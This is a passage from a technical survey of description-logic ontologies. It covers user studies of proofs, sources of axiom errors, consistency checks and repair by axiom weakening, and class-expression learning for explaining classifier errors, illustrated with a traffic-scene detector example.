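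Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2020) tested whole proofs on 16 students who knew some logic. Each student worked through proofs of four surprising conclusions from medical ontologies, such as that amputating a finger counts as amputating a hand. The four proofs were a long text, a short text, a long tree of formulas and a short tree. The students explained each proof aloud and then rated its difficulty. They rated short proofs easier than long ones in both formats, and their experience with logic did not change which format they found easier. The ratings measure how difficult the proofs felt, not necessarily how well the students understood them.

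*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports three follow-up online studies that included scored tasks. One of them, with 173 participants, replaced medical terms with nonsense words so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants ranked trees above text but scored no better with them. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, so the tasks may have been too hard to reveal a difference. The last study, with 108 participants, used easier proofs and replaced the nonsense words with letters, and the average score was 2.30 out of 6. A general reasoning test that had predicted performance in the two previous studies no longer did, and the researchers did not then compare the formats.

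Specialists also disagree about which proofs are easier to understand. In *On the Eve of True Explainability*, ten people who often work with description logics compared pairs of proofs. In one task, six found the forgetting-based proof easier, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another, seven found the steps of a detailed proof from ELK easier than those of a compact forgetting-based proof. Some agreed that a long proof with simple steps is generally better than a short one with intricate steps, but others flatly disagreed, mainly because they felt a short proof gives a better overview.

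None of these studies tested whether people understand a conclusion better with a proof than with a justification alone. Alrabbaa and colleagues list this as future work, along with tests in which domain experts carry out real tasks on an ontology they use.

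## Where the axioms come from and how mistakes in them are found

A justification is only as reliable as the axioms in it. The engineers could write the general axioms of the traffic ontology from common knowledge, because there are only eight and they concern things like vans and children. Developers of larger ontologies draw on experts, documents, existing ontologies, data and language models, and each source has its own drawbacks and typical mistakes.

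### Experts and documents

Many projects begin with competency questions, which are questions the finished ontology must be able to answer. The carmaker's might be "Which scenes contain a vulnerable road user behind a motor vehicle?" To answer it, the ontology needs classes for scenes, road users and vehicles, and a property for occlusion, but it doesn't need the colour of the van.

*Use of Competency Questions in Ontology Engineering* (Monfardini, Salamon and Barcellos, 2023) surveyed 63 ontology engineers. Of these, 92% took their competency questions from domain experts and 87% from papers, books, standards and similar documents. The most common difficulty, reported by 78%, was making sure the questions were necessary and sufficient. About half had trouble wording them, and two-thirds had no guidelines for doing so. Most respondents worked in universities and half were Brazilian, so industrial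 practice may differ. *Discerning and Characterising Types of Competency Questions for Ontologies* (Keet and Khan, 2024) also attributes ambiguous and unusable questions to a lack of guidance. For instance, "Which road users were hidden?" doesn't specify whether a road user behind a hedge counts as hidden.

The main drawback of interviews is that they take up experts' time, and the most likely mistake is a missing axiom. For example, few traffic experts would think to mention that cyclists are vulnerable.

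Taking axioms from standards documents requires less of people's time, but these documents are written for human readers and for a particular purpose. Suppose a road-safety document lists motorcycles among vulnerable road users. The engineers encode this as Motorcycle ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser and add Motorcycle ⊑ MotorVehicle themselves. Each axiom is reasonable, but the ontology already declares VulnerableRoadUser and MotorVehicle disjoint, so it now implies that there are no motorcycles.

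### Existing ontologies

Biomedical ontology authors can reuse terms from BioPortal, a public repository with 1,549 ontologies (*BioPortal*, 2025). Yet Kamdar, Tudorache and Musen (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies*, found that authors mostly write their own. In 377 BioPortal ontologies with 5.7 million terms, they estimated 25–31% overlap, based on labels and synonyms, but less than 9% reuse. Some authors had evidently tried to reuse a term but represented it incorrectly. A reasoner treats such a term as an unrelated name, even though a person may recognize it as the original. Ochs, Perl and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical analysis of ontology reuse in BioPortal*, identified 197 ontologies with reused content, but only 108 of them used the reused classes to model their own.

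A borrowed definition can also have unwanted consequences. If the engineers imported Westhofen and colleagues' definition of a pedestrian as a human who drives no vehicle, and counted bicycles as vehicles, Child ⊑ Pedestrian would imply that no child rides a bicycle.

### Data and language models

Programs can also propose axioms by looking for patterns in data. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (Potoniec, Jakubowski and Ławrynowicz, 2017) describes an algorithm that takes the recorded members of a class and searches for class expressions that enough of them match. Each expression becomes a candidate superclass. The researchers ran the algorithm on DBpedia, a large public dataset, translated the results into English and asked crowd workers whether they were correct. The workers accepted most of them.

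The traffic data show how this can go wrong. All three children, r1, r4 and r7, are behind something, so Child ⊑ ∃occludedBy.⊤ has perfect support. This pattern is in the data because of the choice of scenes. With this axiom, a reasoner would infer that a child standing alone in an empty street is behind some unnamed object.

Disjointness axioms learned from data have a similar problem. Hogan and colleagues describe a method that proposes that two classes are disjoint when each has many members but they share few or none. The carmaker's annotators gave each road user a single label, so nobody is recorded as both a child and a pedestrian. On a larger dataset labelled the same way, a program that ignored the subclass axioms could propose that child and pedestrian are disjoint.

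A language model can turn a competency question or a paragraph of a standard into OWL within seconds, which leaves checking as the main cost. Its mistakes can be hard to see because the syntax and names look right. Suppose the engineers ask for a definition of a hidden road user and receive

$$\text{HiddenRoadUser} \sqsubseteq \text{VulnerableRoadUser} \sqcap \exists\text{occludedBy}.\text{MotorVehicle}$$

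This gives only a necessary condition. The definition needs ≡ in place of ⊑.

A fair test of a drafted ontology must count the false statements it entails as well as the competency questions it answers. An inconsistent draft entails every statement, so it would pass every test whose expected answer is yes.

### Checks in order

The first check is therefore for consistency. *ROBOT* (Jackson, Balhoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that runs a reasoner on an ontology and halts if it finds a contradiction. It would halt at the mined axiom that makes Child and Pedestrian disjoint, because r1 would have to belong to both.

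The next check looks for unsatisfiable classes, which can't have any members. Motorcycle is one, although its axioms pass the consistency check as long as nobody records a motorcycle. ROBOT halts here too. The same check can expose mismatches between ontologies. *Unification of multi-species vertebrate anatomy ontologies for comparative biology in Uberon* (2014) describes how certain outdated references in a zebrafish ontology make its classes unsatisfiable when it is combined with Uberon, an anatomy ontology for many species.

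The engineers then use competency questions as tests. They write down the answer they expect, here s1 to s5, and compare it with the reasoner's. *Towards Competency Question-driven Ontology* (2014) also tests what a question presupposes. In an example it borrows from databases, "nobody" is an unhelpful answer to "Who passed the course?" if the course never ran. Similarly, "Which cars are behind vans?" presupposes that a car can be behind a van. If someone has declared VulnerableRoadUser to be the domain of occludedBy, the class Car ⊓ ∃occludedBy.Van is unsatisfiable. This test would find the mistake even if the data contained no car like r8.

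Finally, an expert reviews unexpected entailments. Suppose an engineer adds the reversed axiom VulnerableRoadUser ⊑ Pedestrian. Together with the original axiom, it makes the two classes equivalent and implies that every cyclist is a pedestrian. The ontology remains consistent, and the competency question still returns s1 to s5. ROBOT can flag inferred equivalences, which Jackson and colleagues say are usually unintended. But many false entailments don't have a recognizable form like this, and only someone who knows the subject can identify them.

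### When a finger counted as a hand

The medical terminology SNOMED CT contained a false entailment of this kind: it implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand (Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, 2008, *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*). *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL* (Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn) reports the same error with the arm instead of the hand.

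The cause was the way SNOMED CT represented body parts. It had three classes for the hand: HandEntity for the whole hand, HandPart for its proper parts, and HandStructure for either. A simplified version of the error needs four axioms:

$$\text{AmputationOfFinger} \equiv \text{Amputation} \sqcap \exists\text{site}.\text{FingerStructure}$$
$$\text{AmputationOfHand} \equiv \text{Amputation} \sqcap \exists\text{site}.\text{HandStructure}$$
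$$\text{FingerStructure} \sqsubseteq \text{HandPart}$$
$$\text{HandPart} \sqsubseteq \text{HandStructure} \sqcap \exists\text{part}.\text{HandEntity}$$

The last two axioms imply that every finger structure is a hand structure. An amputation whose site is a finger structure therefore also has a hand structure as its site, so it meets the definition of AmputationOfHand. A consistency check won't flag this result because it involves no contradiction.

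The SNOMED CT release that Baader and Suntisrivaraporn examined had 379,704 axioms. Their program narrowed these down to 57 and then took half a second to find the six responsible for the error. Most justifications in SNOMED CT are short enough for an expert to read. In a sample of 27,477 subclass relations, 78% had a justification with ten axioms or fewer.

A justification doesn't show which of its axioms is wrong. Here, deleting FingerStructure ⊑ HandPart would remove the false conclusion, but also the correct one that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn point out that using the entity classes in the two amputation definitions would have avoided the error, because only the loss of a whole hand would then count as the amputation of a hand. *Spatial location and its relevance for terminological inferences in bio-ontologies* (2007) distinguishes *at*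 from *of*. The amputation of a toe happens at a foot but is not an amputation of a foot, so the two relations need different properties.

### Repair without losing true conclusions

*Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) describes the classical repair method, which deletes one axiom from every justification of the unwanted statement. The statement that no motorcycle can exist has a single justification, consisting of the two motorcycle axioms and the disjointness axiom, so deleting any one of the three would repair the ontology. But if the engineers delete the disjointness axiom, the ontology no longer entails that a pedestrian is not a motor vehicle.

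They can avoid this by weakening the axiom, replacing it with

$$\text{Pedestrian} \sqcap \text{MotorVehicle} \sqsubseteq \bot \qquad \text{Cyclist} \sqcap \text{MotorVehicle} \sqsubseteq \bot$$

Both statements already followed from the old axiom, so the repair adds no new claims. Motorcycles are now possible, and r1 to r7 are still not motor vehicles.

Troquard, Confalonieri and colleagues (2017), in *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening*, compared automatic weakening with deletion on ten small BioPortal ontologies. They added random axioms until each ontology was inconsistent, repaired it both ways, and counted the subclass relations that only one of the repairs preserved. When the program chose suspect axioms by sampling minimal inconsistent sets, weakening preserved an average of 67% to 82% of these relations, depending on the ontology. When it chose axioms at random, the range was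 55% to 69%, and the advantage over deletion was not always statistically significant. The score counts true and false relations alike, so the experiment shows that weakening preserves more relations but not that it produces a more accurate ontology. The random axioms also may not resemble human mistakes.

*Repairing Networks of EL⊥ Ontologies using Weakening and Completing* (Li and Lambrix, 2024) describes a method that relies on a domain expert for accuracy. In one version, the expert judges every axiom in every justification, and the program removes only the false ones and adds correct axioms to recover as much of the lost knowledge as it can. More thorough repairs generally require more of the expert's time. When several ontologies are linked, the faulty axiom may also belong to an organization that doesn't let others change it.

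### How a missing axiom distorts an explanation

These repair methods start from a false conclusion, but a missing axiom may not produce one. Suppose the engineers forget Cyclist ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser. Every remaining axiom is true, so the ontology passes the consistency check and has no unsatisfiable classes. There is also no justification to inspect, because the problem is that a true conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms.

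The explanation of the detector's misses changes all the same. The F1 score measures how well a description fits by combining precision (the share of matched scenes that are misses) with recall (the share of misses that it matches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Axiom | Scenes described | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
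| present | a vulnerable road user behind a motor vehicle | s1–s5 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |
| missing | a vulnerable road user behind a motor vehicle | s1, s2, s4, s5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| missing | anything behind a motor vehicle | s1–s5, s8 | 4/6 | 4/4 | 0.80 |

Removing the axiom doesn't change the detector's behaviour, but the reasoner can no longer establish that the cyclist in s3 is a vulnerable road user. The engineers' description therefore no longer covers that scene, and its score drops from 0.89 to 0.75. A search limited to "and" and "some" would now select the description in the last row. The safety manager would read that the detector misses anything behind a motor vehicle, although it found the car in s8. A search that also allowed "or" could reach 0.89 again with "a pedestrian or cyclist behind a motor vehicle", but the description would be longer.

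A competency question with s3 in its expected answer would reveal the omission, if someone thought to include a cyclist. Potoniec and colleagues describe a more systematic approach, in which a program generates every subclass axiom that is consistent with the ontology but doesn't follow from it. The user then accepts each axiom or supplies a counterexample. For the traffic ontology, one question would be whether every cyclist is a vulnerable road user. Its 11 class names allow at most 110 such questions, but 1,000 names would allow up to 999,000.

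Comparing names takes less effort. *VO* (2025), on the Vaccine Ontology, describes a tool that looks for pairs of terms with the same difference in wording. If "child behind van" is a subclass of "pedestrian behind van", but "child behind truck" is not linked to "pedestrian behind truck", the tool flags the second link as possibly missing. It would not help with "cyclist" and "vulnerable road user" because they share no words. Human reviewers can find links that such tools and reasoners miss. Wei and Bodenreider (2010), in *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, examine a missing subclass relation and a duplicate class in SNOMED CT that reviewers found after the reasoner had missed them.

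### Are ontologies too expensive?

A common objection is that ontologies cost too much to build and maintain. Good cost data are scarce. *Achieving maturity* (Simperl, Mochol and Buerger, 2010) surveyed 148 projects and called ontology engineering an established discipline, but asked for more research on its economics.

Kamdar and colleagues found a gap between overlap and reuse, which suggests that ontology developers often duplicate work they could have borrowed. But development methods already strongly encourage reuse, so the low uptake may also mean that suitable terms are hard to find and fit in. Mining and language models make axioms easier to write, but they also produce more of them for experts to check.

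Ontologies need maintenance after their first release. *The Ontology of Biological Attributes (OBA)* (2023) reports a team of six regular contributors, even though software imports terms from other ontologies and tests every proposed change. The software saves work, but people still have to decide whether the axioms are true.

The objection is strongest for large, changing domains in which no usable ontology exists. It is weaker for the carmaker because the number of general axioms doesn't grow with the number of scenes. The eight scenes needed 38 assertions and eight general axioms. At the same rate, 10,000 scenes would need 47,500 assertions, but the same eight general axioms would be enough unless the new scenes contained new kinds of things, so most of the work would be in describing the images.

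## Learning a class expression that describes a model's decisions

So far the engineers have written the description of the misses themselves and used a reasoner only to check which scenes it covers. A program can also search for the description, which is called class expression learning or concept induction. The program needs an ontology, some individuals on which the model behaved in a certain way (the positive examples) and some on which it did not (the negative examples). It looks for a short class expression that covers the positives and excludes the negatives. For the detector, the missed scenes s1 to s4 are the positives and s5 to s8 are the negatives.

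### Scoring a candidate

Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo (2026), in *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning*, define the goal for an ontology $\mathcal{K}$, positives $E^+$ and negatives $E^-$ as an expression $H$ such that

$$\mathcal{K} \models H(e) \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{K} \not\models H(e) \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

The ontology has to entail that a positive example belongs to $H$, but for a negative example it is enough that the ontology does not entail membership. Scene s6 therefore counts as excluded from "contains a road user behind a motor vehicle", although the ontology does not determine whether something hides r6. A stricter learner could require a proof that s6 is outside the class, but the engineers would first have to add the closure and disjointness axioms for s6, s7 and s8. Learners usually use the weaker condition,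 so an object the annotator overlooked can lower the score of a true description or raise the score of a false one.

Often no expression separates the examples perfectly, so learners maximize a score such as F1 instead. Before starting the search, the engineers remove the definition of HiddenRoadUserScene from the ontology. It contains their own guess, and the program would otherwise return that name as a one-word answer. These are some of the candidates:

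| Expression | Matching scenes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ (everything) | s1–s8 | 4/8 | 4/4 | 0.67 |
| ∃contains.Pedestrian | s1, s2, s4, s5, s7 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| ∃contains.VulnerableRoadUser | s1–s7 | 4/7 | 4/4 | 0.73 |
| ∃contains.∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle | s1–s5, s8 | 4/6 | 4/4 | 0.80 |
| ∃contains.(VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ ∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle) | s1–s5 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |

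The first row is a useful baseline. When half the examples are positive, a description that fits every example scores 0.67, so "contains a pedestrian" is no better than having no description.

Without the subclass axioms, the expression in the last row matches nothing and its F1 is 0, because no annotator entered VulnerableRoadUser or MotorVehicle as a label. A search that used only the recorded labels, joined by "and" and "some", could reach an F1 of at most 0.73, with "contains something that something hides". If it could also use "or", it could get back to 0.89 by listing children, pedestrians and cyclists behind vans or trucks, but that expression would be longer than the one using the ontology's general classes.

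The highest F1 score an expression can reach without naming individuals is 0.89. Scenes s2 and s5 both contain a pedestrian behind a van, and the ontology describes them identically except for the names of the individuals, so any such expression that covers s2 must also cover s5. An expression that excludes both can cover at most three of the four misses, for an F1 of 0.86. The class {s1, s2, s3, s4} scores a perfect 1, but it only lists the misses and doesn't explain them. Many learners work in ALC, which doesn't allow such lists.

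### Explanation datasets

The detector takes pixels and the reasoner takes individuals, so every example has to exist in both forms. Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, call such a collection an explanation dataset. It has two parts:

- a mapping from each example's name to the data that the classifier needs, such as the image file for s1;
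- an ontology that describes the examples, in which the classifier's output classes must not appear.

The second part includes the rule the engineers followed when they left "missed" out of the traffic ontology. To produce an explanation, the program runs the classifier on the data, groups the names by result, and searches the ontology for what the names in one group have in common.

*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* develops the framework further and gives the example of a classifier that uses a recording of a patient's cough to determine whether the patient should see a doctor. The audio signal means little to a doctor, but if clinicians have described the recordings with terms such as "dry cough", and SNOMED CT relates those terms to each other, the explanation can use the clinicians' terms. The paper argues that this moves the likely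 sources of error from the explanation algorithm to the data and the ontology, where they are usually easier to control. That is plausible, but someone still has to check the data and the ontology for errors.

Dervakos and colleagues apply a stricter test of precision than F1. They call a rule correct if the classifier assigns the class to every example that provably meets the rule's conditions, and they look for correct rules with high recall. The best description in the table above is not correct in this sense, because it matches s5. With only "and" and "some", two correct rules tie for the highest recall, one half, though a safety manager would respond to them quite differently. One describes the misses as vulnerable road users behind trucks (s3 and s4), and the other as children behind motor vehicles (s1 and s4).

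### Searching from the general to the specific

There are infinitely many class expressions, so a program needs a systematic way to generate them. Most learners use a downward refinement operator, a function $\rho$ that takes an expression and returns a set of others that are at least as specific:

$$C' \in \rho(C) \quad\text{implies}\quad C' \sqsubseteq C$$

Starting from ⊤, a program could reach the best traffic description in four steps:

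1. ⊤, with an F1 of 0.67
2. ∃contains.⊤, still 0.67
3. ∃contains.VulnerableRoadUser, 0.73
4. ∃contains.(VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ ∃occludedBy.⊤), 0.80
5. ∃contains.(VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ ∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle), 0.89

The first step does not improve the score, so a search that accepted only higher scores would stop at ⊤. The score falls after the fifth expression. Replacing VulnerableRoadUser with Pedestrian lowers it to 0.75, and replacing MotorVehicle lowers it to 0.67 with Truck or 0.57 with Van.

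Going downwards makes it possible to discard many candidates unseen. A more specific expression can lose matches but never gain any, so a positive example that drops out will not come back. If an expression covers $p$ of the four misses, then none of its refinements can score higher than

$$\frac{2p}{p + 4}$$

For ∃contains.Pedestrian, $p$ is 3 and the limit is 0.86. Once the program has found an expression that scores 0.89, it can ignore all refinements of ∃contains.Pedestrian. *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025) presents PruneCEL, a learner that uses a related fact. If an expression matches none of the examples, neither will its refinements. PruneCEL avoids generating such expressions. According to the paper, this makes it faster than similar learners.

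Some early learners worked upwards instead, generalizing from individual examples. According to *EvoLearner* (2021), critics argued that this produces descriptions too specific to the examples, and later systems searched downwards or combined both directions.

The best-known downward learner is CELOE, part of the DL-Learner framework developed by Jens Lehmann and colleagues. It repeatedly picks a promising expression, refines it and scores the results, with a preference for short expressions. CELOE's own heuristic is more elaborate, but a simple penalty shows what such a preference does. Suppose the program subtracts a fixed amount from F1 for every class or property name in the expression, counting ⊤ as one name:

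| Expression | Names | F1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | **0.57** |
| ∃contains.VulnerableRoadUser | 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| ∃contains.∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle | 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| ∃contains.(VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ ∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle) | 4 | 0.89 | **0.69** | 0.49 |

Doubling the length penalty reverses the whole ranking and puts "everything" first, even though the detector and the scenes are unchanged. Anyone who publishes a learned description should therefore report the length penalty the search used.

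Refinement operators also have theoretical limits. An ideal operator is finite (each expression has finitely many refinements), proper (each refinement is strictly more specific) and complete (repeated refinement can reach every more specific expression). According to *RHOG* (2016), Lehmann and colleagues showed that an operator for EL has all three properties, one for ALC is complete but not finite, and no ideal operator exists for logics more expressive than ALC. *Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (2021) notes that learners mostly use operators that are finite, proper and weakly complete (every expression can be reached from ⊤, but not necessarily from every more general expression).

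*SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (2023) points out that EL has no ideal refinement operator once an ontology's axioms have to be taken into account. A program can use an operator that ignores the ontology instead, but any such operator allows refinement sequences of non-elementary length, longer than any fixed tower of exponentials. The paper also compares two closely related operators within the same algorithm, and only one guarantees that the algorithm needs just a moderate number of examples to find descriptions that probably hold for new cases too.

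### Faster ways to search

For each candidate, the program has to ask a reasoner which individuals belong to it, and a hard problem can involve thousands of candidates. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues identify this as a major bottleneck and reduce it by reusing earlier answers. In the traffic ontology, a naive program would test all 23 named individuals against every expression. But only the eight scenes contain anything, so once the program has stored the members of ∃contains.⊤, it needs to test only those eight for any expression that begins with ∃contains. In tests with five reasoners and four datasets, the cache reduced the time for finding members by up to 80% with slow reasoners and up to 20% with fast ones. (For the complete learning task, the abstract reports a speed-up of as much as one order of magnitude and the introduction as much as three.)

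Other systems generate their candidates differently:

| System | How it finds an expression | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CELOE | refines ⊤ step by step | many calls to the reasoner |
| ECII | calls the reasoner once, then combines the results | considers only expressions of a restricted form |
| EvoLearner | turns random walks through the data into expressions, then mutates and recombines them | depends partly on chance |
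| NCES, ROCES | a neural network translates the examples into an expression | needs training first; the output may not fit |
| SPELL | asks a logic solver for a fitting expression of size 1, then 2, and so on | in its basic form, needs an exact fit |

Kamdem Teyou and colleagues report that EvoLearner is faster and more accurate than CELOE. ECII's results are mixed. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018), by ECII's developers, includes one task on which ECII with default settings was slower and less accurate than DL-Learner, and another on which both found perfect solutions but DL-Learner was much faster. How much time ECII saves by calling the reasoner only once depends on how long each call takes, which varies with the ontology.

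*Neural Class Expression Synthesis* presents NCES, which took about a second per problem on average. Its network produces an expression without searching, so the time hardly depends on how far a search would have to go to find the answer. A reasoner can then check the expression, which makes an occasional bad answer easy to catch. Another learner, DRILL, keeps the refinement steps of a search but trains a network to choose between them.

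SPELL's method, bounded fitting, is the only one in the table designed around a guarantee about accuracy on new cases. It returns a smallest expression that fits the examples. Because there are relatively few small expressions, one is unlikely to fit a large set of examples by chance. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (2025) extends the method from EL to ALC. On the traffic scenes, the basic method would fail because no expression separates s2 from s5. If the engineers dropped s5, it would return the description with four names, because no shorter expression covers all the misses and excludes s6, s7 and s8.

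Most published comparisons come from the developers of one of the systems compared, and a learner's speed depends on the reasoner it uses, so an engineer choosing between these systems should try two or three on their own data. They could start with Ontolearn, a Python library for handling class expressions.

### Descriptions of image classifiers

*Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test on six photographs, with three outdoor warehouses as positives and three indoor warehouses as negatives. People had already listed the objects in each photograph, and the researchers linked these objects to SUMO, a general-purpose ontology with about 25,000 terms. DL-Learner returned ten solutions, including "contains a window", "contains a building", "contains a transitway" and "contains no floor".

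Some of these solutions use general classes that no annotator had entered, which is what an ontology is supposed to contribute. Others need careful interpretation. "Contains a self-connected object" separates the pictures only because of how SUMO arranges its classes. SUMO places roads under that class, but in ordinary English a shelf or a floor is also an object in one piece, and the indoor pictures were full of them. The solution "contains no floor" depends on a closed-world reading, because the ontology did not state that the annotators had listed every object.

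Four more small experiments exposed other weak points. The search distinguished market scenes from warehouse scenes by the presence of a sentient agent, but one warehouse picture showed a man driving a forklift, whom the annotators had not recorded. It described mountain scenes as containing a body of water because all four pictures happened to show a river or lake. Sarker and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. A more basic limit is that they used the dataset's scene labels in place of a network's outputs. The experiments therefore show that the search can describe a way of sorting images, but not that its descriptions match a trained model's behaviour.

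Dervakos and colleagues used real classifiers. Their most informative test used CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial images with deliberate biases. Every image in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training and validation images the cube is always grey. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on the validation images. For the first class, the correct rule with the highest recall was "contains a large grey object and a large cylinder". This rule includes the colour, which should be irrelevant, but doesn't require the grey object to be a cube.

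On the same dataset, four rules reproduced 85.1% of the network's decisions. Two rule-learning methods that require tabular data reached 77.2% with 20 rules and 58.1% with 42. In a table, each object is assigned to fixed columns, so a rule about "some large cube" may need a separate version for each position. On a simple mushroom dataset that fits naturally in a table, all three methods performed about equally well. The ontology therefore seems to help mainly when decisions depend on relations between objects.

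The choice of examples also mattered. When Dervakos and colleagues used the true labels instead of a network's output, 600 examples were enough to recover the definitions of all three classes, but so were 43 carefully chosen ones. The useful examples were near the border between classes, with similar descriptions but different labels. For the carmaker, a scene like s9, with a cyclist in plain view and a hidden car, would be more useful than ten more scenes of children behind vans.

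Some of the rules learned from photographs of animals were informative, and others were not. For one network, the rule for "aquatic animal" was "contains a surfboard", and further checks confirmed that the network tended to label pictures of surfers as aquatic animals. Another rule described domestic animals as animals wearing something man-made, which covers both a dog in a collar and a cat in a bow tie. A third rule described wild animals by "nose", "plant" and "ear". Dervakos and colleagues traced this to annotators who had recorded body parts in some pictures but not in others, so the rule probably reflected the annotators' habits.

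### A graph neural network

Images need annotation before a search can begin, but some models already take things and relations as input. A graph neural network labels the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a payment network, by repeatedly combining each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. The graph's node types can serve as classes and its edges as properties.

*Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) tests this on an artificial graph for which the right answer is known. The graph consists of a large random graph with 1,000 small "houses" attached. Each house has a roof node of type A, two middle nodes of type B and two bottom nodes of type C. The network classified B nodes by whether they belonged to a house, and was right 97% of the time.

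To explain the network's decisions, they used a beam search. It starts with 10,000 random expressions, adds a mutated copy of each, keeps the best 10,000 and repeats these steps ten times. They compared two ways of scoring an expression. The first score is the network's average output on 100 small graphs generated to satisfy the expression, minus a penalty for the expression's length. The second is the expression's fidelity to the network on a separate artificial dataset of the same kind. The table gives the results for the top expression from each search and for the shortest correct description of a house.

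| Expression chosen by | Fidelity on test data | Overlap with the house | Highest network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| network output on generated graphs | 0.50 | 0.45 | 12.52 |
| fidelity on a separate dataset | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| the researchers (shortest correct description) | 0.93 | 1.00 | −1.91 |

The expression whose generated graphs drew the strongest response from the network was useless as a description. Its fidelity was about 0.50, and an expression that matched no node would have had about the same, because about half the B nodes belong to houses. The expression with a fidelity of 0.97 describes the house fully, yet the network responded only weakly to its generated graphs. Generated graphs that drive a network's output to an extreme may tell us little about its ordinary decisions.

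The search was limited to EL, so it could use neither "or" nor counts. Köhler and Heindorf give the example of an account that is fraudulent if it sends money to at least two accounts, business or personal, that pay a known criminal. EL can describe special cases of this pattern but not the pattern itself.

### From expressions to sentences

Safety managers don't read ∃ and ⊓, so someone has to put the result into words. A template is enough for simple expressions. It turns "p some C" into the property followed by "a C", and "C and D" into "a C that is D". The traffic description then reads "contains a vulnerable road user that is hidden by a motor vehicle".

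English is less precise than the logic, though. "Hidden only by motor vehicles" suggests to most readers that something hides the road user, but the OWL expression with "only" also covers road users whom nothing hides. Careless wording can also leave unclear whether one road user meets both conditions or two meet one each. To catch such errors, a team could have a second person or program translate the sentence back into OWL, then use a reasoner to check whether the two expressions are equivalent.

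Language models can write more natural sentences than templates. *Rule2Text* (2025) tested three language models on if-then rules mined from knowledge graphs. Human judges found the explanations most accurate and readable when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included each variable's type, which an ontology can supply. Complex rules remained difficult. A later *Rule2Text* paper (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) reports that additional training improved the explanations considerably, particularly on a specialized biomedical dataset. These rules are not OWL expressions and contain no "only", so the results may not apply to the OWL expressions that are hardest to put into words.

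The sentence should also state how well the class expression fits the data. "The detector misses vulnerable road users behind motor vehicles" is false of s5, so a more accurate sentence is "All four misses involve a vulnerable road user behind a motor vehicle, but the detector found one such person."

*Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022), by Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, examined whether people find learned descriptions meaningful. It used explanations that ECII produced from a large class hierarchy based on Wikipedia's categories. In a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants found ECII's explanations more meaningful than partly random ones, but less accurate than those written by people.

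Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, repeated the test with the same 45 pairs of image sets and added the language model GPT-4. Each set contained eight photographs of one type of scene. Participants saw two lists of seven concepts and chose the one that better captured what the first set had and the second lacked. The researchers analysed the choices of 265 people:

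| Comparison | Choices | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|
| people v. ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% |
| people v. GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 v. ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% |

Results varied a lot around the averages, and ECII beat GPT-4 on 12 of the 45 pairs. For a set of beauty salons, GPT-4's list included "public transport". For bakeries, though, ECII listed basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person and wall, and lost heavily. Most of that list fairly describes how the inside of a bakery differs from the outside of an apartment building, but participants preferred lists that named the bakery. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may well do better against people.

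Participants in these comparisons judged pictures and words, not a classifier, so a description can seem right to them and still be unrelated to how a model made its decision. GPT-4's lists also weren't checked for which examples each concept covers, as a reasoner does for a class expression.

### Does a good fit reveal the cause?

The most serious objection to learned descriptions is that the search uses only which examples the model got wrong and what the ontology contains about them, not the model's internal workings. A description can fit the errors because it names their cause, because it names something that tends to accompany the cause, or by chance.

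An F1 of 0.89 on eight scenes is weak evidence that a description captures a real pattern in the detector's misses, because a search can reach that score by chance. Suppose the detector missed four of the eight scenes at random. There are 70 ways to choose those four. With only "and" and "some", a search would find a description with an F1 of at least 0.89 for ten of the 70, or one in seven. If it could also use "or" and "not", and treated the records as complete, it would find one for all 70.

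Several descriptions may also fit equally well, as in Sarker's ten solutions. For the traffic scenes, the flat expression "contains a vulnerable road user and contains something behind a motor vehicle" has the same F1 as the nested one. A length penalty would favour the nested expression, which has four names instead of five, but being shorter doesn't make it more likely to be the cause. Scene s9 can distinguish them, because only the flat expression predicts a miss there.

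One reply to the objection is to test the description on new examples. If $N$ candidate expressions are in play, the probability that one with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ randomly chosen examples perfectly is at most

$$N(1 - \varepsilon)^m$$

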